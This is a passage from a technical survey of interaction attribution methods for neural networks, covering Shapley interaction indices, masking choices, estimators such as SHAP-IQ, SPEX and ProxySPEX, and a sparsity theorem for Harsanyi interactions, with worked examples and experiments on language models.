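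They haven't yet removed these features from a model to see whether its behavior changes. Dooms and Gauderis also suggest linking the features of successive layers. In a bilinear model, this might turn a fourth-degree interaction into a product of two quadratic features that a person could label separately, but neither paper attempts it.

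## Shapley interaction indices

A researcher can measure interactions without looking at a network's weights, by removing parts of the input in different combinations and recording the output. Shapley interaction indices turn these measurements into a score for each pair or larger group of inputs. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Three common indices all recover the pair terms of a purely quadratic function exactly. For other functions, they divide interactions among three or more inputs differently, so a pair's score, and sometimes its sign, depends on the index.

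### From subsets to Möbius coefficients

Every index starts from a value function v, which assigns a number to each subset S of the inputs. The number v(S) is the model's output when the researcher keeps the inputs in S and removes or replaces the rest. The inputs can be words, image patches or features inside the network.

Suppose a sentiment classifier's score for a review is 0 with neither "not" nor "good", −1 with only "not", 2 with only "good", and −2 with both. The separate effects add up to 1, but the joint effect is −2. The difference, −3, is the pair's Möbius coefficient, also known as its Harsanyi dividend. For a set S of any size, the coefficient is

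m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. Adding up the coefficients of all the subsets of S gives back v(S), so together they describe the function completely.

The Shapley value reduces the 2ⁿ coefficients of n inputs to one number per input. That number is the average change in the output when the input is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) note in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that this is equivalent to splitting each Möbius coefficient equally among the inputs in its set. "Not" therefore gets −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 and "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The value 0.5 does not show that "good" adds 2 on its own but subtracts 1 after "not".

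The Shapley value is the only rule for scoring individual inputs that satisfies four axioms. Linearity means the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. Symmetry gives interchangeable inputs equal scores, and the dummy axiom gives zero to an input that never changes the output. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the output with all inputs present minus the output with none. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that many rules satisfy these axioms once pairs also receive scores, so each index needs a further condition.

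### Three ways to score a pair

The effect of input i may change when input j is also present. If the inputs in a set T are already there, the change is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

When T is empty, this is the pair's Möbius coefficient. All three indices average Δᵢⱼ(T) over every set T that contains neither i nor j, but with different weights. For n inputs in total and t inputs in T, the weights are:

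| Index | Weight of Δᵢⱼ(T) |
|---|---|
| Grabisch–Roubens | t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 2 t! (n − t − 1)! / n! |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6 (t + 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)! |

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published their index in 1999. It follows from a recursive rule that sets the interaction of i and j to the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. Single inputs keep their ordinary Shapley values. These already add up to the whole output, so adding the pair scores can change the total, and the index violates efficiency.

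Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) restored efficiency in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. The researcher chooses a maximum group size, called the order. Groups below that size get their Möbius coefficients, and groups of that size share the coefficients of all larger groups. At order 2, an input's own score is therefore its effect when all other inputs are absent.

Faith-Shap treats the scores as a model of the value function. It chooses scores for single inputs and pairs so that, for every subset, the scores of the inputs and pairs inside it add up as closely as possible to v. This is a least-squares fit in which a subset of size s has a weight proportional to

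(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set, which guarantees efficiency.

| | Grabisch–Roubens | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Further condition | Recursive rule | Smaller groups get only their own Möbius coefficients | Best fit to all subsets |

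### Quadratic functions leave no choice

The bilinear layer in an earlier example had an interaction matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and an input of (1, 3). If we set absent features to zero, the output is 1 with only the first feature, 9 with only the second, and 22 with both. The pair's Möbius coefficient is 22 − 1 − 9 = 12, which equals the coefficient of the mixed product, 4, times the activations 1 and 3.

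For a quadratic function with any number of features, all three indices equal the coefficient of the product of i and j times their two activations. Every term that lacks i or j cancels in Δᵢⱼ(T), which leaves only their product, so Δᵢⱼ(T) is the same for every T. The weights of each index add up to one, so each index equals this shared value. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that their index and the older one agree whenever no product contains more than two features.

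An attention score before the softmax works the same way if the query features and key features count as separate inputs. The score of each query-key pair is then its pair term. An index therefore adds nothing to what the weights and activations already provide for a single bilinear layer or a single attention score. It is useful for a SwiGLU layer, for attention weights after the softmax, or for a whole network.

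### An AND of three features

A function that equals 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, that of the triple. For any two of the features, Δᵢⱼ(T) is 0 when the third is absent and 1 when it is present. The Grabisch–Roubens index and Faith-Shap weight these two cases equally, while Shapley–Taylor gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
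|---|---|---|---|
| Grabisch–Roubens | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 |

The Grabisch–Roubens pair scores add up to 1.5, more than the function's highest value of 1. Faith-Shap's negative scores for single features improve the fit, even though no feature ever lowers the output. The function's true values are 0 with one feature present, 0 with two and 1 with three. Faith-Shap predicts −1/6, 1/2 − 2/6 = 1/6 and 1, while Shapley–Taylor predicts 0, 1/3 and 1, so Faith-Shap's total squared error is half as large.

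Dhamdhere and colleagues object to negative scores of this kind. In one of their examples, each of three features adds 1 on its own, and all three together add a further c. The Grabisch–Roubens index has no separate score for a feature's effect alone, so they compute one by subtracting half of each of the feature's pair scores from its Shapley value. This gives 1 − c/6 (their paper prints 1 − c/3, an arithmetic slip), which is negative if c is above 6. Faith-Shap gives the same score, so their objection applies to it too.

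The gap between the indices grows with the number of features in the interaction. For an AND of ten features that outputs 1 when all ten are present, the 45 pair scores add up to 5 under Grabisch–Roubens, 1 under Shapley–Taylor and about 2.5 under Faith-Shap. Counting nonzero pair scores would therefore give 45 interactions for a function that has only one.

An interaction index can also be 0 for features that do interact. A majority vote among three features equals 1 when at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a Möbius coefficient of 1, and the triple has −2. The Grabisch–Roubens index and Faith-Shap both give every pair 1 − 2/2 = 0, while Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

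The choice of index can change even the sign of a score. Tsai and colleagues describe a job for up to 11 people that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, but each pair reduces it by 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the −0.1 from friction, and Grabisch–Roubens gives 0. Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1, because a person working alone achieves nothing, so the pairs' scores must add up to the entire payoff.

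How much this matters for language models depends on the size of their higher-order coefficients. Ren and colleagues found that these were usually close to zero in OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on texts from a reading comprehension dataset. But small coefficients can add up. With twelve inputs, there are 4,017 groups larger than a pair, and each pair's score includes a share of the coefficients of 1,023 of them.

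### What replaces an absent input

A network needs a value for every input, so an "absent" input has to be replaced with something else. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes three common choices: a fixed value, a value drawn from the data regardless of the inputs that are present, or a value drawn from examples in which the present inputs have the same values.

Suppose the model computes xy, and both x and y are 1. In the data, x and y are always equal, and are 0 and 1 equally often. With only two inputs, all three indices equal the pair's Möbius coefficient, so any difference comes from the replacement:

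| Replacement | Neither | Only x | Only y | Both | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average value, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Drawn regardless of present inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drawn to match present inputs | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The last score is negative because each feature already reveals the other, so the second one adds no information. This redundancy is a property of the data, and the model still multiplies x by y. Enouen and Liu show that Shapley values and Faith-Shap can't distinguish redundancy from a real joint effect when the values that replace missing inputs depend on the inputs that are present.

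The other replacements can create combinations that never occur in the data, such as x = 1 with y = 0, and the model may behave strangely on them. A fixed replacement is easier to interpret when the question is what a network computes, as long as the researcher checks that the result doesn't depend on such unusual inputs.

The exact match for quadratic functions also requires replacing features with zero. With other fixed values, the pair's score is the coefficient times the product of the differences between each activation and its replacement. If the first feature's average activation in the bilinear example were 1, the same as its activation there, replacing it with that average would lower the pair's score from 12 to 0.

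Text has no natural value for an absent word, so researchers have deleted words, set their embeddings to zero, or replaced them with mask or padding tokens. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good", which reads as praise, while replacing it with a mask token leaves a gap that could stand for either "not" or "very". This makes it hard to compare interaction scores from studies that treat absent words differently.

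### The cost of computing an index

Calculating the indices exactly generally requires running the model on every subset of the words, which takes 16,384 runs for 14 words and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Researchers therefore estimate the indices from a sample of subsets.

The simplest estimation method adds inputs in random orders. For Shapley–Taylor, each order gives one value of Δᵢⱼ(T) for every pair, where T is the set of inputs that come before both i and j. For the Grabisch–Roubens index, each order helps to estimate only the pairs that are adjacent in it. Each update needs several runs of the model, so the method is slow.

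Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) use each run more efficiently in *SHAP-IQ*. They rewrite an index as a weighted sum of outputs, in which the weight depends only on the size of the subset and how many members of the pair it contains. A single run can then update the estimates for all pairs. The estimates are correct on average, and after K samples the probability of missing the true score by more than ε is at most

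σ² / (K ε²)

Here σ² is the variance of the weighted outputs. If σ² is 1, then 2,000 samples are enough to ensure that the probability of an error greater than 0.1 is at most 5%. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many samples.

For Faith-Shap, a researcher can run the least-squares fit on a sample of subsets. Tsai and colleagues counted how many model runs each index needed to reach an average squared error below 0.001, using random orders for the other two indices:

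| | Movie reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing data, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Grabisch–Roubens | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| All subsets | 32,768 | 131,072 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the estimation methods rather than the indices. On another sentiment model, Fumagalli and colleagues found that SHAP-IQ gave much better estimates than random orders for the two indices other than Faith-Shap, but regression was better for Faith-Shap. On artificial functions with 30 inputs, SHAP-IQ was the most accurate for all three indices.

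*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, ProxySHAP. It fits a set of decision trees to sampled outputs as a stand-in for the model, and calculates the index exactly for the trees. It can then use the SHAP-IQ formula to estimate what the trees missed and add that as a correction. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier methods with both small and large samples, and it can handle more than a thousand inputs.

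The correction doesn't always help. For Grabisch–Roubens scores of groups of size k ≥ 2, its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples, where n is the number of inputs. With 60 inputs, triples may therefore need about 60 times as many samples as pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 inputs or when the number of samples is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹.

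Without the correction, ProxySHAP gives a nonzero score only to groups of inputs that appear together on some path through a tree. Most groups therefore score exactly zero, even if the model itself has many weak interactions. Methods for still longer texts assume from the start that few Möbius coefficients matter.

### Distance, syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Early applications to text mostly showed that the indices could find familiar patterns. In a sentiment classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues found a strong interaction for the negation in "won't be disappointed". Tsai and colleagues found that "Never" and "forgot" each lowered BERT's score for one film review, while their interaction strongly raised it. These examples were selected, so they don't show how many pairs matter in an ordinary sentence.

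In 2024, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) looked for general patterns in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*. They compared GPT-2, which predicts the next token, with BERT, which predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. For each pair of tokens, they computed

‖f(all) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both)‖ / ‖f(all)‖

where f is the list of probabilities for every possible token, and the bars stand for the length of the vector. A padding token replaced each absent token. The study refers to this as the Shapley–Taylor index, but it is a single difference with all the other tokens present, not an average over subsets. In the AND of three features, it would give each pair 1 instead of 1/3. Because a length can't be negative, it also doesn't show whether two tokens reinforce or weaken each other.

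Distance had the largest influence on the strength of interactions. Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were farther apart and when the predicted token was farther from them. At short distances, interactions were much stronger in GPT-2 than in BERT.

Singhvi and colleagues then compared pairs of words that were equally far apart in the sentence. They measured syntactic distance by counting the grammatical links between two words, such as the link from an adjective to its noun. Syntactically closer words tended to interact more strongly, and every statistically significant correlation was in this direction. The pattern was clearer in BERT, especially for words far apart in the sentence.

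One might expect the words in a fixed expression such as "break a leg" to interact strongly, because its meaning can't be worked out from the separate words. In BERT they did so at all distances, most clearly when the predicted token was nearby. In GPT-2 the effect appeared only when the words were further from each other and from the predicted token. In English, German and Turkish, tokens within the same word interacted less than other neighboring tokens. The researchers suggest that a missing piece of a word is easy to guess from the rest, so removing it changes little.

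These results are averages over many sentences. A text of 50 tokens has 1,225 token pairs, and the same average could come from a few strong interactions or many weak ones.

### Interactions between features in newer models

A pair's score in these indices has no direction, so it doesn't show whether "not" changes the contribution of "good" or the other way around. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) addresses this by calculating how much each token changes the credit that another token receives. For Google's Gemma models, the credit comes from AttnLRP, a method that traces an output back through the network. The effect of one token on another can then differ from the reverse effect, but this depends on how credit is assigned. With ordinary Shapley values, the two effects would always be equal.

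An index can also take a model's internal features as inputs, as in a Shapley–Taylor check of crosscoders (dictionaries of features shared by several layers). Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) studied SAE features this way in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They took the 16 most active features at one token, removed different combinations of them and ran the remaining layers. They left the rest of the residual stream unchanged, including the SAE's error.

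They fitted each model's responses first with a separate effect for each feature, and then with effects for all 120 pairs of features added. This resembles Faith-Shap, except that it weights every subset equally. They tested three models, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on six tasks, including subject-verb agreement and comparing numbers.

The separate effects were usually enough to predict which combinations would produce the larger responses. Across the 18 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.978 on combinations left out of the fit. Adding pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in every setting. Adding 120 randomly chosen triples instead helped less, but a few of the 560 possible triples could still be important.

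The SAE's directions also interacted less than other directions in the same space. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same total. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, separate effects typically left 12% of the variance unexplained for the mixtures, compared with 2% for the SAE features. The mixtures left more variance unexplained in all 18 settings.

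These interactions are small partly because the changes to the residual stream are small, and almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, separate effects predicted the ranking even better in eight of nine settings. They measured the benefit of all 120 pairs together, so we don't know whether a few pairs would have been enough.

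Interactions were much stronger when the researchers added features to steer a model. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained on new combinations, and adding pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. Interactions among three or more directions may account for part of the remainder, but so may estimation error, because the fit estimated 137 coefficients from 512 combinations.

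## Do a few word combinations explain a language model's output?

Two groups of researchers have argued that a few word combinations explain a language model's output. One group, mostly at UC Berkeley, developed SPEX and ProxySPEX, which approximate a model's output on long texts with at most a few hundred terms. The other, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proved that under certain conditions a network has few large Möbius coefficients, which the group calls Harsanyi interactions. Both groups study the effect of removing words or passages from the input, not features inside the model. In their experiments, short lists of combinations predict much of the output, but the length of the list depends heavily on how the researchers measure it.

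### From masked texts to Fourier coefficients

A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets of words that a researcher could keep while masking the rest. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, record one number for each subset they test, such as a classifier's score for a positive review. For a model that writes answers, the number reflects how likely the model still is to give its original answer. The Fourier transform turns all 2ⁿ numbers into 2ⁿ coefficients, one for each set of words T:

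F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S), summed over all subsets S

Here f(S) is the output when only the words in S remain, and |S ∩ T| is the number of words in T that remain. The sum of all the coefficients, with a minus sign on each one for which |S ∩ T| is odd, equals f(S).

The earlier sentiment classifier scored 0 with neither "not" nor "good", −1 with "not", 2 with "good" and −2 with both. Its coefficients are:

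| Set of words | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| "not" | −1 | 1.25 |
| "good" | 2 | −0.25 |
| Both | −3 | −0.75 |

When both words are present, the Fourier terms add up to the correct score, −0.25 − 1.25 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −2. A word's average effect on the score is −2 times the Fourier coefficient for that word alone. The coefficient for "not" is 1.25, so adding "not" lowers the score by 2.5 on average.

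The number of interactions in a function can depend on which kind of coefficient is used to count them. An AND of three words has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but eight Fourier coefficients, all of size 1/8. An output that is 1 when an even number of the n input words are present and −1 when an odd number are present has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, but all 2ⁿ of its Möbius coefficients are nonzero.

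Kang and colleagues chose Fourier terms because they are less sensitive to noise than Möbius terms. This noise is mainly small, irregular changes in the output that no short explanation would capture. A Fourier coefficient averages over all 2ⁿ outputs, so these irregularities largely cancel. The Möbius coefficient of k words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs without averaging. If a text has ten words and each output has an independent error of about 0.1, the error in each Fourier coefficient is about 0.003, while the error in a Möbius coefficient is about 0.2 for a pair of words and 3.2 for all ten. An earlier method that searched for Möbius coefficients directly failed in practice for this reason. SPEX finds the large Fourier coefficients first, then converts them into Möbius coefficients or Shapley indices without running the model again.

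### Finding the large coefficients

SPEX can't test every subset of a long text, so it assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and uses masks designed to reveal them.

It starts with eight random mask patterns and runs the model on all 256 combinations of them. A Fourier transform of these 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every coefficient of the full text falls into exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.

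To find out which words that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with some words switched from masked to visible or from visible to masked. The coefficient's sign reverses if an odd number of its words are switched and stays the same if an even number are, so the pattern of signs identifies the words. For example, if the coefficient belongs to "never" and "fails", switching only "fails" reverses the sign, but switching both words doesn't.

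Switching one word at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 words. SPEX instead switches about 50 groups of words, taken from a BCH code, a code for correcting errors in digital messages. The basic decoder identifies a set of words correctly if the number of words plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which can reveal more coefficients. It groups the coefficients into 256 sums in three separate ways, so two large coefficients that share a sum in one grouping will probably be in different sums in another.

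In the main experiments, this took 21,504 runs of the model for 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 inputs. The number of runs grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of inputs. For the shortest texts, the runs outnumber the possible subsets of inputs.

### How much of the output a few terms predict

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 movie reviews and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic. The researchers masked words in the reviews and in DROP, and whole sentences in HotpotQA. A small classifier, DistilBERT, rated the reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions.

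Faithfulness here is the share of the output's variance that an explanation predicts on 10,000 new random masks. LIME, a common method, gives each input a separate weight. Where the inputs were short enough, the researchers also fitted every pair or larger group up to a fixed size:

| Input | SPEX | LIME | Best fit of all groups | Average SPEX terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 370 |
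| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | Too slow | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | Too slow | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | Too slow | 73 |

SPEX beat LIME in every row, so interactions matter. They matter most when the model has to combine a few passages, as in the shorter HotpotQA examples. In the longest reviews, the effects of individual words account for 59% of the variance, and SPEX accounts for 12 percentage points more.

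The evidence that few terms are enough is weaker. SPEX reproduced the model's output on the shortest reviews almost perfectly, but it used 37% of all possible terms on average. For the longest reviews, it used a tiny share of the possible terms but missed 29% of the variance. The missing variance could come from a few large terms that SPEX didn't find or from a great many small ones. SPEX also searches only 768 sums for coefficients, so it couldn't have returned many thousands of them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if the output isn't sparse.

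The random masks also keep about half of the inputs. For a 1,000-word review, nearly every mask keeps between 450 and 550 words. The scores therefore measure how well SPEX predicts the model's response to texts with about half their words missing. The model may respond differently when only one or two words are missing.

For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues compared the interactions with sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other indices. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked a set of sentences without saying how they combine. The overlap therefore suggests that SPEX finds relevant text but can't confirm that the model needs the three sentences jointly.

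SPEX can also help researchers form hypotheses about why a model makes a mistake. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley" that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem.

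### Adding a hierarchy

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for three words usually comes with large coefficients for the pairs and single words among them.

To test this, they listed the sets of words or image patches with the largest Fourier coefficients for 20 reviews and 20 captioned images. They removed one word or patch at a time from each set and checked whether the smaller set was also on the list. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets were.

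Some of this hierarchy may come from using Fourier terms. The AND of three words has equally large Fourier coefficients for the triple, all its pairs and all its single words, so it would score 100% on this test. In Möbius terms, the same function has a nonzero coefficient only for the triple.

ProxySPEX runs the model on inputs with words masked at random and trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. A decision tree checks whether one word is present, then another, and so on. Boosting adds many trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The hierarchy helps because a tree can easily find a three-word interaction if the first word makes a difference by itself.

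The algorithm computes a tree's Fourier coefficients exactly from its structure. At each split, it combines the coefficients of the two branches: half their sum gives the coefficients for sets that exclude the word at the split, and half their difference gives the coefficients for sets that include it. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients predicted the output as well as the full list from the trees.

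The figure of 200 describes the trees, which only approximate the model. It also depends on how much loss of accuracy the researcher accepts. The version of ProxySPEX that Thies and colleagues describe keeps the fewest coefficients whose squares make up 95% of the total. As they raised this cutoff, the estimated interaction indices moved closer to those from their own method, which uses the complete trees.

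Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples with 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. They used 4,096 to 16,384 runs for 256 inputs. Across the datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear fit that gives each input its own weight and sets many weights to zero. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. With so few runs, SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the upper end of the range.

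ProxySPEX does badly when the hierarchy it assumes is missing. In one artificial test, the output depended on ten random groups of five inputs, with no effects from smaller groups. This function is extremely sparse, but the trees had no smaller effects to guide them toward the right groups.

### Interactions between attention heads

The same method works for parts of a model. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three neighboring layers of Llama 3.1 8B as the inputs and the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history as the output. They switched off random subsets of heads 5,000 times, which took about 2.5 hours on one GPU, and fitted both ProxySPEX and LASSO to the results.

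They then used each fit to decide which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, the model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX chose than with those LASSO chose or the best of 5,000 random choices. They repeated this for the first, middle and last layers. In the later layers, interactions made up a larger share of the sum of the squared coefficients, mainly because of interactions between heads in the same layer.

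The experiment itself probably creates some of these interactions. After switching off some of a layer's heads, the researchers scaled up the combined output of the rest to compensate, doubling it if half the heads remained. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many others in its layer remained, even if the heads didn't otherwise interact. The researchers used this scaling in all three groups of layers, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase in later layers.

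### A theorem about sparse interactions

The Shanghai group began with experiments, reporting in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) that Harsanyi interactions are very sparse. Ren and colleagues then tried to prove when they must be sparse.

Let ū(m) be the average output over all masks that keep m of the n words, minus the output with every word masked. The theorem has three conditions:

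- No interaction involves more than M words, where M is smaller than n.
- The average ū(m) never falls as m grows, so the model becomes more confident, on average, as it sees more words.
- The average doesn't fall too quickly when more words are masked. If m′ is smaller than m, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) for some constant p. With p = 1, halving the number of words leaves at least half of the average output, and with p = 2 it leaves at least a quarter.

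The proof starts from the chance that all the words in an interaction survive the masking. For an interaction of k words, this chance is C(m, k)/C(n, k), where C counts the possible choices. If Aₖ is the sum of all interactions of exactly k words, then

ū(m) = Σₖ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] Aₖ

The second condition keeps ū(m) from being negative, and the third caps it at mᵖ times ū(1). Enough values of ū(m) determine all the sums Aₖ, so these bounds on ū(m) also limit the sums. Ren and colleagues show that the sums grow roughly like nᵖ⁺ᵟ, where δ is a correction that depends on the sums.

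If the interactions of k words mostly have the same sign, a limited sum leaves room for only a limited number of large ones. With a threshold τ for "large", their number is at most

|Aₖ| / (τ |ηₖ|)

where ηₖ is the sum Aₖ divided by the sum of the interactions' absolute values. For a sense of scale, 100 words form 161,700 triples, while 100ᵖ is only 1,000 when p is 1.5.

The three conditions aren't enough without this last step about signs. Suppose each of 100 words adds 1 to the output, and each of the 4,950 pairs has an interaction of 1 or −1, split evenly. The pairs cancel on average, so ū(m) = m and all three conditions hold with M = 2 and p = 1. Yet every pair interacts as strongly as any word acts alone. Ren and colleagues treat such cancellation as a separate case and note that the limit is then much higher. When the cancellation is exact, there is no limit. Finding out how much cancels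 requires measuring the interactions first.

### Thirty to fifty interactions among ten words

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. In each sentence they chose ten meaningful words, which have 1,024 subsets, then masked different subsets and recorded the log-odds of the next word. They counted an interaction as large if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one in the sentence.

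| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet the second condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Large interactions in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Large interactions in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average limit from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The counts are averages and vary widely between sentences. Even where the second condition fails, the models have few large interactions, so the measured sparsity doesn't depend on the theorem. The theorem's limit is quite loose, at 18 to 29% of all subsets.

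The third condition held, with values of p around 0.9 to 1.5. It can fail, though, as it did in a small network trained to tell whether a string of ten digits contains an odd number of ones, where the values ran from 9.9 to 19.7. The test of the first condition was weaker. Interactions among many words were small, but the researchers set M to 9 when they compared the counts with the theorem. With ten words, this rules out only the interaction that involves all of them.

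The conditions therefore have some experimental support, but only for ten selected words at a time. The researchers also dropped sentences in which the model predicted a word such as "the", or in which masking the ten words barely changed its confidence. It is unclear whether p stays this low when a model combines hundreds of words.

### What changes the count

The researchers also adjusted the outputs before counting interactions. To remove noise, they let each output shift by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the unmasked and fully masked sentence, and chose the shifts that made the interactions as sparse as possible. An interaction of five words combines 32 outputs, so these shifts can change it by up to 32 × 4% = 128% of that difference. An interaction of all ten words can change by up to 41 times that difference. Some correction is reasonable, since noise creates spurious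 interactions in the same way. But the published counts don't show how sparse the interactions were before the adjustment.

The threshold for counting an interaction as large matters too, because it depends on the strongest interaction. If the strongest doubles and the rest stay the same, fewer count as large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) repeated the check on newer models and also found most interactions close to zero. But for each model and dataset, it pooled the interactions from 20 texts and divided them by the strongest in the pool, so one text with an unusually strong interaction could make the other 19 look sparse.

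The choice of output score can create interactions. Suppose a word's log-odds are −4 with two context words masked, −2 with either one present and 0 with both present. Each context word adds 2, so there is no interaction in log-odds. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which give an interaction of about 0.28. Ren and colleagues used log-odds, while the experiments with SPEX and ProxySPEX used classifier scores, the likelihood of a whole answer and accuracy, so their counts of interactions are not comparable.

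The unit of masking also limits which interactions researchers can find. Masking whole sentences in HotpotQA hides every interaction between words in the same sentence. Ren and colleagues found that interactions stayed sparse when they enlarged the masked regions in images of handwritten digits, but they didn't run a similar test on text.

### Do the same interactions return?

As with lists of pair terms, fifty interactions per sentence give a compact description of a model only if many sentences share them.

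The best evidence that different inputs share interactions comes from outside language. Ren and colleagues cite experiments by Li and Zhang in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), which found that inputs of the same category share many large interactions. To compare inputs, Li and Zhang divided them into matching parts, such as the seat, light and front wheel of each motorbike, but two ordinary sentences have no such matching parts.

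Ren and colleagues also argue that interactions must transfer, since otherwise the number of patterns in a network would explode. But the theorem doesn't rule that out, because it limits only the number of interactions on a single input.

Independent criticism of the theorem is hard to find, and the clearest warning comes from the same group. The group often adds OR interactions to its descriptions of outputs, because an OR of ten words would otherwise need 1,023 Harsanyi interactions. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, point out that an output can be divided between ANDs and ORs in many ways. They ran the usual method twice on the same BERT model and the same sentence, with different starting values. The 100 strongest interactions from the two runs overlapped by only 21%.

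Harsanyi interactions computed directly from fixed outputs are unique, so this problem doesn't affect them. But the problem still shows that two equally sparse explanations of one output can be very different. Chen and colleagues respond with a method that looks for interactions common to two models, such as BERT-base and BERT-large. It finds more shared interactions than the usual method, as expected, because it rewards sharing. They tested whether models share interactions on the same input, which doesn't show that interactions recur across sentences.

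### Few word combinations, many pair terms

Even a perfect list of word interactions wouldn't show how many feature pairs a model uses. Suppose x, y and z each stand for a different word, and equal 1 when that word is present and 0 otherwise. One attention head adds xy + xz + yz to the output, and a later component subtracts xz + yz. The output is then xy, which is one interaction between two words, although the model computed five products to produce it.

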